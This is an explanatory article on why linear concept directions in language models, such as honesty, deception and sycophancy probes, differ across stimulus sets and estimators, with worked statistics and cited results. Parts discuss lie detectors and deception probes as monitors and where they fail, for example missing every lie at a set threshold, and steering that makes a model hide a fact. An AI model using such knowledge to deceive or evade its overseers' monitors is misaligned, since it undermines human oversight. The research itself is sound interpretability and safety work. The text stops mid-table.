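# Why Different Datasets Yield Different Directions for the Same Concept in Language Models

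## How concept directions are extracted and compared

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. As it processes a text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers who study these activations often represent a concept such as truth, refusal or fear as a single direction in the space of activations. To find this concept direction, they collect texts that contain the concept and texts that lack it, then compute a vector that separates the activations of the two groups. They can use the vector to detect the concept or to change what the model writes. A different collection of texts for the same concept often gives a vector that points elsewhere but may work about as well.

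Honesty directions can be extracted from quite different datasets. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) compares a range of published lie detectors by rebuilding them on Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. One detector, based on work by Samuel Marks, Max Tegmark and Lennart Bürger, is trained on true and false sentences about the locations of cities and about Spanish-to-English translations. Another follows a recipe from *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) and uses only true scientific facts, each appearing once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to answer untruthfully. Each dataset yields one vector, and either vector could reasonably be called an honesty direction.

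The vector from the instructions and the vector from the statements detect slightly different things. In one test, the model plays a character who privately holds a false belief, such as Nora, who believes that 7 × 6 = 13. The instruction vector separated true answers from false ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, while the statement vector reached 0.62. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random true answer above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. In another test, earlier examples in the conversation made false answers more probable than true ones, and the statement vector did better, with 0.98 against 0.59 for the instruction vector.

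The statement and instruction detectors differ in how they were extracted as well as in their texts, so the contrast between them shouldn't be attributed to the texts alone. The statement detector is a logistic regression on the last token of each sentence, without chat formatting. The instruction detector is a principal component computed over nearly all the tokens of a reply. A fair comparison has to account for the fitting method, the choice of tokens and the formatting, along with any other step in turning texts into a vector.

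### From texts to activations

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Most work on concept directions takes activations from the residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads from and adds to. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence gives 320 vectors. Researchers have to choose which of these to keep. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) writes that choice as a function of the model, input texts, layer, component within the layer and token position. Changing any of these can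 change the resulting vector.

Extracting a concept direction starts with a stimulus set, a collection of texts that differ in whether the concept is present. For truth, Poulis and colleagues use true statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and false ones of the same form. They train on 1,116 of the 1,594 statements. Other stimulus sets contrast instructions. One instruction in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) tells the model that it is "a dishonest AI assistant and must always be deceptive". Stimulus sets also vary widely in size. Zou and colleagues found 5 to 128 examples enough for most purposes. Von Klinski and colleagues tested one detector derived from a single question with the answers "yes" and "no", and another derived from 129,776 responses.

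Researchers must also choose a token position. They usually use the last token of the statement, because each token in these models can draw only on the tokens before it, so the last one can draw on the whole sentence. That token may be a full stop in one stimulus set and a colon in another, which adds another difference between the sets, so Poulis and colleagues ran a control with matching punctuation. For their own detector, Von Klinski and colleagues prefer the marker that ends the model's turn, since it is identical in every example and has little meaning by itself. Averaging over all the tokens of a reply is also common.

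The choice of layer can strongly affect how well a direction works. Poulis and colleagues separated true and false statements about cities almost perfectly from layer 4 onwards. But the directions from layers 4 to 10 ranked negated statements ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") almost exactly backwards. From the middle layers on, the same method worked on both kinds of sentence. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, found a similar pattern in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They extracted a deception direction and tested it on replies in which the model denies knowing something it knows. The direction scored an AUROC of 0.936 at layer 40 but only 0.109 at layer 20, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

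### From activations to a direction

The simplest estimator is the difference in means. Let $a_i^+$ be the activations for the $n_+$ texts with the concept and $a_i^-$ those for the $n_-$ texts without it. Then

$$d = \frac{1}{n_+}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+} a_i^+ \;-\; \frac{1}{n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_-} a_i^- .$$

The vector $d$ runs from the centre of one group to the centre of the other and depends only on those two centres. Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, computes directions this way from 200 pairs of prompts per concept.

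A linear probe is a classifier with one weight per dimension. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, a logistic regression, the probability that a statement with activation $h$ is true is

$$p(y=1 \mid h) = \sigma\!\left(w^\top (h-\mu)\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $\mu$ is the average training activation. Training adjusts $w$ until the probabilities fit the labels, and the finished $w$ is the direction. Unlike the difference in means, $w$ depends on how the activations spread around the two centres, so it can tilt away from the line between them if that separates the training examples better. It also has a great deal of freedom: with 1,116 training statements and 4,096 dimensions, many different vectors can fit the labels perfectly.

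The choice of estimator can determine whether two directions appear similar. Pandey compares a direction for false statements with one for sycophancy, defined here as agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. The difference-in-means directions have a cosine (a measure of alignment, defined below) of 0.44 to 0.73 on six models, but the logistic probe directions are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1. According to Pandey, the probes differ because they fit variation specific to each task as well as what the tasks share.

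The third common estimator works on pairs. The researcher subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, then takes the first principal component of the differences, which is the line along which they vary most. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference is taken in the same order, as the activation with the concept minus the one without it, the average is the shift that the pairs have in common, and subtracting it removes that shift. Zou and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of every other difference, so that the common shift becomes part of the variation. The sign of a principal component is also arbitrary. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) chooses the sign at each layer by a majority rule over labelled examples.

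### Representation engineering

Much of this practice took its present form in 2023, though the classifiers it uses are older. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that probing was most popular in 2016–2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information such as syntactic categories or sentence length, and catalogued many such features. Barez and colleagues caution against reading too much into the mere presence of information.

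Zou and colleagues developed the approach into a general programme called representation engineering. They modelled their procedure on brain imaging, in which researchers design a stimulus and a task, record the activity, and fit a linear model. For a concept such as truthfulness, they use a template to ask the language model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a passage, and record the activation just before it would answer. They used the resulting vectors to monitor models and change their behaviour across honesty, emotion, power-seeking, fairness and several other subjects.

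Zou and colleagues extracted a truthfulness direction from each of three stimulus sets: fifty questions from a science benchmark, five examples that a model had written, and six sample questions paired with false answers. On TruthfulQA, a test with many questions that invite popular misconceptions, the three directions from the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat reached accuracies of 65.9%, 69.8% and 69.8%, compared with 29.9% for the standard scoring method. Similar accuracy does not show that the three vectors point the same way, though Zou and colleagues took it as a sign that the model has one consistent internal concept of truth. Later work has concentrated on this difference between similar accuracy and similar direction.

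### Cosine similarity and its chance level

The standard comparison between two directions $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u^\top v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}.$$

Cosine similarity ignores length. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions. Values near all three occur in practice. Al Zami and colleagues rebuilt one of their directions from a new set of questions and got a cosine of 0.99 with the original. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the directions for spontaneous and instructed lies had cosines of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), when the model is instructed to lie, the direction from false to true statements becomes orthogonal to its honest counterpart in the middle layers and nearly opposite to it in later layers.

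Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in absolute value, which is 0.016 for $d$ = 4,096. If we rotate the space so that one vector lies along an axis, the cosine is a single coordinate of the other vector. The squares of that vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Unlike in two or three dimensions, almost any two random directions in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular.

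A cosine of 0.2 is hard to interpret. It corresponds to an angle of about 78 degrees, with only 4% of either vector's squared length lying along the other, but it is also about thirteen times the chance level. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), the cosine between two datasets' directions for an object's orientation never exceeded 0.20, yet these directions were still mostly more similar to each other than to directions for other concepts.

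The $1/\sqrt{d}$ figure also assumes that every direction is equally likely, which is hardly true of vectors computed from real activations. Pandey compared the cosines between sycophancy and lying with those from 500 random permutations. The 95th percentile of the permuted cosines ranged from 0.30 to 0.50 depending on the model, so a cosine of 0.2 would be unremarkable. A likely reason is that activations vary along few directions. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) estimated the effective dimensionality of their data at under 100, in a space of 8,192 dimensions.

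### Reading, steering and ablation

Researchers use a concept direction in three ways, and two directions can give similar results in one use but not in another. Here, $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to unit length and $h$ is an activation.

Reading a direction means computing the score $h^\top \hat v$ to estimate how strongly the concept is present. This doesn't change the model, so it shows only a correlation. A direction that ranks examples well can still be useless for flagging them if the threshold is badly placed. For example, the layer-40 direction with the AUROC of 0.936 flagged none of the 139 lies at the threshold its benchmark prescribes.

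Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation, $h' = h + c\,\hat v$, to see how the output changes. Ablation removes the activation's component along the direction, $h' = h - (h^\top \hat v)\,\hat v$, to test whether the behaviour depends on it. When Pandey removed the sycophancy direction from Gemma-2-27B, a Google model, the rate at which it agreed with users' mistaken beliefs rose from 10.5% to 100%.

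Zou and colleagues warned that a direction that is effective for reading a concept may not control it, and Al Zami and colleagues found an example. They obtained one direction by training a probe on honest and deceptive instructions, and another by taking the difference in means between deceptive and honest characters played by the model. The two directions detected lies that neither had been trained on about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.971 and 0.977. The team then steered the model with each direction while it answered questions about an embarrassing fact it had a reason to hide. The character direction reduced disclosure of the fact by 0.28 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the probe reduced it by 0.09, which the experiment could not distinguish from zero. The test used only 27 scenarios and one AI system to grade the answers, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain.

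### Five candidate explanations

Two stimulus sets for the same concept may give different directions for at least five reasons, and more than one can apply at once. For example, Ying and colleagues suggest that a single probe may mix a general direction with others specific to its dataset.

1. The difference may be sampling noise. A stimulus set is a finite sample, and a second sample from the same source would give a somewhat different vector even if the model had exactly one direction for the concept.

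2. Each vector may carry features peculiar to its stimulus set, such as its format, its topic or the presence of an instruction. *Probing the Probes* (2025) gives a parallel from image models: most photographs of horses show pastures, so a horse detector may in part be a pasture detector.

3. The model may encode one concept in several dimensions, with each stimulus set picking out a different mixture of them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) starts from such a picture of truth, in which a second direction depends on whether the sentence is affirmative or negated. Cones, which allow only non-negative mixtures, are a variant of the idea.

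4. One name may cover several concepts. Zou and colleagues separate truthfulness, where assertions match the facts, from honesty, where they match what the model believes, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) keeps the label "a deceptive instruction is present" apart from the label "the answer is false". In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), the scores of probes for different types of deception rise together for some pairs of types, move in opposite directions for others, and for others again are unrelated.

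5. The measure of agreement may mislead. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a cosine well below 1 to mean genuinely different directions, but the cosine counts every dimension equally, including the thousands along which activations barely vary. Two directions could disagree in those dimensions and still give nearly the same score to every text the model is likely to meet.

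## Why directions can differ and still classify equally well

A linear classifier reduces an activation to a single score, and its accuracy depends only on how well the scores of the two classes separate. Many different directions can separate them equally well. In a space of thousands of dimensions, two directions can be nearly perpendicular while each classifies more than 95% of the same examples correctly.

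Let $\delta$ be the true difference between the class means, the vector that the difference in means would return with unlimited data. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance within each class, a matrix that records how much the activations of one class vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Along a direction $w$, the average scores of the two classes lie $w^\top\delta$ apart, and the scores within a class have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}$. The signal-to-noise ratio is the gap divided by the spread:

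$$\mathrm{SNR}(w) = \frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma w}} .$$

If the scores in each class follow a normal distribution and the threshold lies halfway between the two class averages, the accuracy is $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}/2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $z$. An SNR of 2 gives an accuracy of 84.1%, 4 gives 97.7% and 6 gives 99.9%. The AUROC is $\Phi(\mathrm{SNR}/\sqrt{2})$, so a direction with 95% accuracy has an AUROC of about 0.99.

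Specifying a direction in 4,096 dimensions takes 4,095 numbers, but the SNR is a single number, so many directions must share the same SNR. In the simplest case, $\Sigma = I$, the activations vary equally along every dimension and the SNR is $\lVert\delta\rVert\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $\delta$. If $\lVert\delta\rVert = 6$, the direction $\delta$ classifies 99.9% of examples correctly, and any direction 57 degrees away from it classifies 95% correctly. Two such directions on opposite sides of $\delta$ are 114 degrees apart, so their cosine is −0.41 even though both are good classifiers. In a large space, they are far more likely to differ from $\delta$ in unrelated ways, which makes their cosine about $\cos^2 57° = 0.30$.

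### Sampling noise

An average over $n$ examples has an error with variance $1/n$ along each dimension when $\Sigma = I$. The difference between two averages has twice that, which adds up to $2d/n$ over $d$ dimensions. Two difference-in-means vectors from independent samples both contain $\delta$, but their errors are unrelated. Their dot product is therefore $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ on average, while the squared length of each is $\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2d/n$. This gives an expected cosine of about

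$$\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert^2}{\lVert\delta\rVert^2 + 2d/n} .$$

With $d$ = 4,096 and $\lVert\delta\rVert = 6$, the values are:

| Examples per class | Cosine between two extractions | Accuracy of each | Length of each vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.12 | 85% | 17.6 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 95% | 10.9 |
| 500 | 0.69 | 99.4% | 7.2 |
| 2,000 | 0.90 | 99.8% | 6.3 |

Accuracy gets close to its maximum with far fewer examples than the direction needs to stabilize. At 100 examples per class, the combined error in each vector is longer than $\delta$, but it is spread over 4,096 dimensions and mostly unrelated to the difference between the classes. Each vector has a cosine of 0.55 with $\delta$, which is enough for 95% accuracy. The cosine between the two vectors is the square of 0.55, or about 0.30, because their errors are unrelated to each other.

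*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that using more contrasting examples to build a steering vector shrank the raw difference between positive and negative activations but improved steering. The last column helps explain this result. If much of a small-sample vector's length is error, averaging over more examples should make the vector both shorter and better.

Researchers have studied this noise in most detail in image classifiers. Their version of a concept direction is the concept activation vector, usually the weights of a linear probe that separates examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, measure the vector's variability by its total variance, the sum of the variances of its coordinates. They prove that, under mild conditions, this total variance falls as $1/N$ for logistic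 regression, where $N$ is the number of random examples. For the difference in means, it equals the sum of the diagonal of $\Sigma$, divided by $N$, which is $d/N$ when $\Sigma = I$. When they raised $N$ from 10 to 300, computing 50 vectors at each size, the variance fell roughly as $1/N$ in image, tabular and text models and in models that combine images with text.

Wenkmann and Garreau redraw only the random examples and keep the concept examples fixed, because labelled examples are hard to get (Broden, a widely used image dataset, has about 50 per concept) and random ones are plentiful. But the error from the concept examples doesn't shrink as $N$ grows. In the worked example, 50 concept examples and an unlimited supply of random ones leave an error of $d/50$, the same as $2d/100$. Two researchers who each collected their own 50 concept examples would still get directions with a cosine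 of only 0.31 between them.

Reusing examples also makes agreement look better than it is. If two extractions with 100 examples per class share their positive examples and differ only in the negatives, the noise from the shared examples appears in both vectors, and the expected cosine rises from 0.31 to 0.65. In general, if redrawing one class gives a cosine of $c$ and both classes are equally noisy, redrawing both would give $2c - 1$.

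Directions estimated from real activations can agree more closely than the case $\Sigma = I$ predicts. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*, extracted sentiment directions from pairs of messages about the same topic, one pleased and one annoyed. They split fifteen topics into halves of 28 and 32 pairs, computed a difference in means from each half, and averaged the cosine between the two over 100 splits. In English, the average cosines at the final token ranged from 0.74 to 0.87 across four models, far above the 0.12 that the table gives for 30 examples. Agreement depends on the total variance of the errors relative to $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which can be small even in a high-dimensional space if most of the variation lies along a few dimensions. Subtracting one message from another on the same topic also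 reduces the variance by cancelling much of what the topic contributes.

The same procedure gave much less stable directions in Yoruba, with cosines of 0.10 to 0.40. In the AfroLlama model, the two halves' vectors had a cosine of only 0.33, but a logistic probe at the same layer classified 74% of the messages correctly. In Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, the cosine was 0.10 and the probe's accuracy was 62.5%. The probe was trained on ten other topics, so its accuracy shows that sentiment could be read at that layer, but not that either half's vector would classify the messages equally well. The halves also covered different topics, so topic differences as well as noise may have lowered the cosines.

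### Redundant coordinates

Even without any noise, two directions can classify equally well if the model represents the concept more than once. Suppose the classes differ by 4 standard deviations along each of two orthogonal coordinates, and the variation on one is unrelated to that on the other. A classifier that uses only one coordinate has an SNR of 4 and an accuracy of 97.7%, whichever coordinate it uses, and the cosine between the two classifiers is 0. An equal mixture of the coordinates has an SNR of 5.7 and an accuracy of 99.8%, and every positive mixture does at least as well as one coordinate alone.

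Redundancy alone would not make two datasets yield different directions, because the difference in means is the equal mixture when both coordinates shift in the examples. The datasets also have to differ in which coordinate they shift. For example, instructions to lie might shift one coordinate and false statements the other. Each dataset would then yield one of the two perpendicular directions, and both directions would score 97.7% on a test where the coordinates shifted together. Ablation would reveal the redundancy, because removing either direction from the activations would leave the other intact and a new probe could still reach 97.7%.

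This redundancy concerns the information a classifier can use. Separately, different steering vectors can have the same effect because they differ only along dimensions that don't affect later layers.

### Parts that belong to one stimulus set

A more common worry is that each vector contains the concept plus something peculiar to its examples. A simple model writes the direction from stimulus set $i$ as

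$$v_i = s\,u + \sqrt{1-s^2}\;r_i ,$$

where $u$ is a unit vector that all the sets share and $r_i$ is a unit vector for the remainder, at right angles to $u$ and to the remainders of the other sets. Two extractions then have a cosine of $s^2$. If $s = 0.5$, each has a cosine of 0.5 with the shared vector but only 0.25 with the other. A cosine of 0.25 can therefore hide a substantial common part. Averaging brings it out, since the remainders point in different directions and partly cancel. The mean of ten extractions has a cosine of

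$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s^2)/10}} = 0.88$$

with $u$.

Here, each direction classifies its own dataset well and the other dataset less well. If $\Sigma = I$ again and the class means in each dataset differ by 6 along that dataset's $v_i$, each direction is 99.9% accurate on its own dataset and 77% accurate on another. The shared vector $u$ is 93% accurate on both, so it would score below the dataset's own direction in any test on a single dataset, even though it better summarizes what the datasets have in common. The mean of the directions extracted from ten datasets is 91% accurate on an eleventh.

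Tětková, Scheidt and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Graphs for Empirical Concept Retrieval*, found a similar pattern in data2vec, an image model. They trained classifiers for five concepts, including bicycles, cats and sheep, once on photographs from Wikimedia Commons and once on photographs from Pascal VOC, a standard labelled dataset. The cosine between the two directions for a concept was only 0.15 to 0.35. In the model's later layers, the Wikimedia directions still classified 65–85% of the Pascal VOC images correctly, compared with 80–90% of Wikimedia images. In a version of the model fine-tuned to classify images, the cosines were 0.2 to 0.5 and the accuracy across datasets was 73–97%.

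Noise probably doesn't account for all of this difference. When Tětková and colleagues kept the positive examples but drew new negatives, the cosines were about 0.7 to 0.85. The rule $2c - 1$ suggests that redrawing the positives as well would have given about 0.4 to 0.7. The rule is only approximate here, because they fitted a classifier instead of taking the difference in means. Still, the observed 0.15 to 0.35 is below that range, which points to a real difference between the two collections of photographs. For the fine-tuned model, the ranges overlap, so the evidence for a real difference is weaker.

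How much two stimulus sets share can also depend on the model. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-in-means vectors, one from contrasting examples and one from synthetic examples, both meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Their cosine was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. In the simple model, $s$ therefore ranges from about 0.9 to nearly 0. The comparison used a different layer in each model, which may account for some of the variation.

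The shared vector $u$ may represent something other than the concept. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) extracted emotion directions from a speech model using recordings of ten speakers, then compared the directions from one half of the speakers with those from the other half. The two anger directions had a cosine of 0.65, but anger from one half and surprise from the other had a cosine of 0.60. The two happiness directions had a cosine of 0.60, and happiness and surprise had a cosine of 0.59. Most of what these extractions share seems to be common to several high-arousal emotions. When all the directions came from the same ten voices, about a third of the apparent similarity between different emotions was due to speaker identity.

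Averaging can't remove a feature that every stimulus set contains. Said and colleagues found an extreme example in AfroLlama when they averaged the activations over all the tokens of each Yoruba message. At layer 2, the sentiment directions from different topics agreed at 0.94, which would normally be an excellent result. But the sentiment direction also had an absolute cosine of 0.997 with a direction for sentence length. The team excluded layers where this overlap was 0.15 or more, which ruled out every layer in that setting.

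### Different estimators on the same data

Changing the estimator can change the direction even when the texts, layer and token position stay the same. The difference in means approaches $\delta$ as the sample grows, whatever $\Sigma$ is. The direction with the highest SNR is Fisher's linear discriminant, $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$, which gives more weight to dimensions where activations vary little within a class. Logistic regression also approaches the direction of $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ when both classes are normally distributed with equal covariance. If $\Sigma = I$, then $\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ are the same.

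When $\Sigma \neq I$, the targets can lie far apart and still classify almost equally well. Suppose the classes differ by 4 along one coordinate, where the standard deviation is 1, and by 0.03 along another, where it is 0.05. The difference in means is (4, 0.03), which lies almost exactly along the first coordinate. Fisher's discriminant divides each entry by the variance and gives (4, 12), which lies mostly along the second. The cosine between them is 0.32, but their accuracies are 97.7% and 97.8%. The second coordinate adds very little information, but it varies so little that even a large weight on it adds little noise to the projection. A cosine that weights dimensions by their variance, such as the Mahalanobis cosine, would be 0.99.

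Measured cosines between estimators are often higher than this. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, computed both a logistic probe and a difference in means from the same replies, using 50 training scenarios each for honesty and compassion. Averaged over layers, the cosines were:

| Model | Compassion | Honesty |
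|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Herbster and colleagues attribute the 0.80 to the greater overlap between honest and dishonest activations in Qwen, which makes tilting away from the difference in means more useful for logistic regression.

The standard penalty on large weights in logistic regression may also keep the two estimators' directions similar. With equally many examples in each class, the first gradient step from zero weights points exactly along the difference in means. A heavy penalty keeps the solution close to that direction, while a lighter one lets it move towards the direction that best separates the training examples. Rescaling each dimension to unit variance before training, which is also common, moves even a heavily penalised probe part of the way towards $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Two studies that both report "a logistic probe" may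 therefore be estimating quite different directions. Wenkmann and Garreau found that different estimators gave very similar vectors in experiments on images, tables and text, which fits the compassion results better than the result for honesty in Qwen.

Probe weights also tend to be less reproducible than differences in means. Said and colleagues fitted logistic probes and computed differences in means on each half of their topics, then compared the results between halves. The differences in means agreed better in all 23 combinations of model, language and token choice that they could test, though six of the confidence intervals for the gap included zero. For English in Gemma 4 E2B, the cosine between halves was 0.86 for the differences in means and 0.52 for the probes. In the larger E4B model, a probe classified every English test message correctly at a layer where the cosine between the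 two halves' probe weights was only 0.68. The comparison somewhat favours the difference in means because the team had chosen layers where it was stable. A different penalty on the probe weights might also narrow the gap.

A perfect score on held-out examples from the same dataset is not enough to choose between estimators. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* reports an AUROC of 1.000 for deception with both a logistic probe and the difference in means when the score is averaged over the tokens of a reply. The logistic probe was better on role-played lies, at 0.706 against 0.654, but the difference in means was better for steering. The researchers added each direction to honest transcripts, at twice the natural gap between the classes, and asked the model whether the assistant was being deceptive. The difference in means moved the model's answer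 by 1.53 times the usual difference between honest and deceptive transcripts, and the logistic direction moved it by 0.13 times that difference.

Principal component analysis, unlike the other methods, finds the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which the two activations in every pair differ by exactly the same vector. The difference in means recovers that vector, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences don't vary. In real data the differences always vary somewhat, but the variation may follow sentence length or topic instead of the concept.

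### What happens when data are added

If two extractions differ only through sampling noise, their directions converge at a predictable rate as the data grows. If their cosine is $r$, the ratio $r/(1-r)$ grows in proportion to the number of examples. With twenty times as many examples, the ratio rises from 0.44 to 8.8 and the cosine from 0.31 to 0.90, as in the table above. Doubling the sample turns $r$ into $2r/(1+r)$, which has been known in psychological testing since 1910 as the Spearman–Brown formula. The Yoruba direction in Gemma 4 E2B has a cosine of 0.10, and raising it to 0.9 would take about 80 times as many pairs, or about 2,400 in each half.

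Those pairs would also have to cover new topics. If part of each vector comes from the topics used to extract it, adding messages about the same topics would make the estimate of that part more precise but leave the cosine below 1. Adding new topics would average that part out, as taking the mean of ten extractions does. Whether something counts as noise therefore depends on what the researcher resamples.

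Two coordinates can be redundant, meaning that each carries information about the same concept. If one stimulus set varies only the first coordinate and another varies only the second, the directions found from the two sets have a cosine similarity of 0, however large the sets are. Pooling the sets gives a direction that mixes the two, but both original directions still classify well on data where the coordinates vary together.

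Different estimators don't converge to the same direction unless $\delta$ and $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ point the same way. The cosine similarity between their estimates may even fall as data are added. In a small sample, a heavily penalised probe stays close to the difference in means and shares its errors, but the penalty usually has less effect in a larger sample.

In practice, several of these causes will operate together. If two stimulus sets share half of each direction ($s = 0.5$) and the other values match the worked example, the expected cosine is 0.08 with 100 examples per class and 0.22 with 2,000. Adding more examples of the same two kinds cannot raise the expected cosine above 0.25.

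## Measuring agreement between two extractions

Two extracted directions may have a low cosine because they differ in dimensions that hardly affect the scores they give to texts, or because of sampling noise. To check whether the scores agree, we need activations from those texts. To check for noise, we need to repeat each extraction on separate examples.

### The Mahalanobis cosine

The Mahalanobis cosine weights each dimension by how much the activations in a chosen dataset vary along it. Let $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ be the total covariance of that dataset, computed over both classes together. The Mahalanobis cosine of $u$ and $v$ is

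$$\frac{u^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, v}{\sqrt{(u^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, u)\,(v^\top \Sigma_{\text{tot}}\, v)}} .$$

The numerator is the covariance between the scores $u^\top h$ and $v^\top h$, and the denominator is the product of their standard deviations. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the correlation between the two directions' scores on the same texts. Dimensions along which the activations never vary have no effect on it, however large the weights on them.

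When the classes are the same size, $\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \Sigma + \tfrac14\delta\delta^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is again the covariance within each class and $\delta$ the difference between the class means. In the earlier example of redundant coordinates, the classes differ by 4 along each of two coordinates with unit noise, so $\delta = (4, 4)$ and

$$\Sigma_{\text{tot}} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 4 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

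The two coordinate axes have an ordinary cosine of 0 but a Mahalanobis cosine of $4/\sqrt{5\cdot 5} = 0.8$. Texts with the concept tend to score high on both axes, and texts without it tend to score low on both.

Now suppose the concept shifts only the first coordinate in another dataset, so $\delta = (4, 0)$. The off-diagonal entries of $\Sigma_{\text{tot}}$ become 0, and so does the Mahalanobis cosine between the same two axes. Because the cosine depends on the dataset, it means little unless we know which texts the covariance was computed from.

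Scores can also agree for reasons unrelated to the concept. Suppose a third coordinate follows sentence length and has a standard deviation of 5, and the two directions are (1, 0, 0.5) and (0, 1, 0.5). Their ordinary cosine is 0.2. On texts that vary in length but not in the concept, their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.86, because length dominates both scores. A high Mahalanobis cosine is therefore evidence of agreement about the concept only if both directions also separate the classes in that dataset.

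### How well it predicts transfer

Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to explain why some truth probes work on new datasets and others fail. They trained a logistic probe on each of ten truthfulness datasets in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and tested it on the others. They then compared each probe with the one trained on the test dataset, using the test dataset's covariance for the Mahalanobis cosine. A linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine predicted transfer AUROC with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. In simulations with five kinds of data, the $R^2$ was always at least 0.95 for the Mahalanobis cosine but fell as low as 0.01 for the ordinary cosine.

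A follow-up by Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, covers 24 datasets in three domains. Ten concern truthfulness, six the gender of a text's author or subject, and eight are general language benchmarks on tasks such as sentiment, topic and yes/no questions. The team split each target dataset in half. They used one half to obtain the reference probe and the covariance, and the other to compute the AUROC, so that overfitting could not directly inflate the relation.

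| Model and datasets | $R^2$, Mahalanobis cosine | $R^2$, ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The Mahalanobis cosine also reached at least 0.93 at the other three layers tested in the 70B model. The ordinary cosine did worst on the general benchmarks, where it had almost no linear relation to transfer.

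Standardizing each activation coordinate before taking a cosine is a poor substitute for estimating a full covariance matrix, although it takes much less compute, because it ignores the correlations between coordinates. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte ignored these correlations and weighted each coordinate only by its own variance, $R^2$ fell from 0.980 to 0.438 on truthfulness and from 0.936 to 0.002 on the general benchmarks.

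### Why the relation is nearly linear

The explanation uses the signal-to-noise ratio from the previous section. Let $s$ be the SNR of a probe on the target dataset, and let $z$ be the highest SNR that any direction can reach there. Fisher's discriminant, $w^* = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$, reaches that maximum. Because $\Sigma w^* = \delta$, the covariance between the probe's scores and the discriminant's scores depends on the probe only through $w^\top\delta$, the gap it produces between the classes. The Mahalanobis cosine between the probe and the discriminant then works out to

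$$\frac{s}{z}\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2/4}{1+s^2/4}} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} \quad\text{as } z \text{ grows.}$$

If the scores within each class are normally distributed, the probe's AUROC is $\Phi(s/\sqrt2)$. Both quantities rise steeply near $s = 0$ and then level off. They do so at similar rates, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line, with a slope of $1/\sqrt\pi \approx 0.56$ at the centre:

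| SNR of the probe | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC | Straight line, $0.5 + 0.56 \times$ cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
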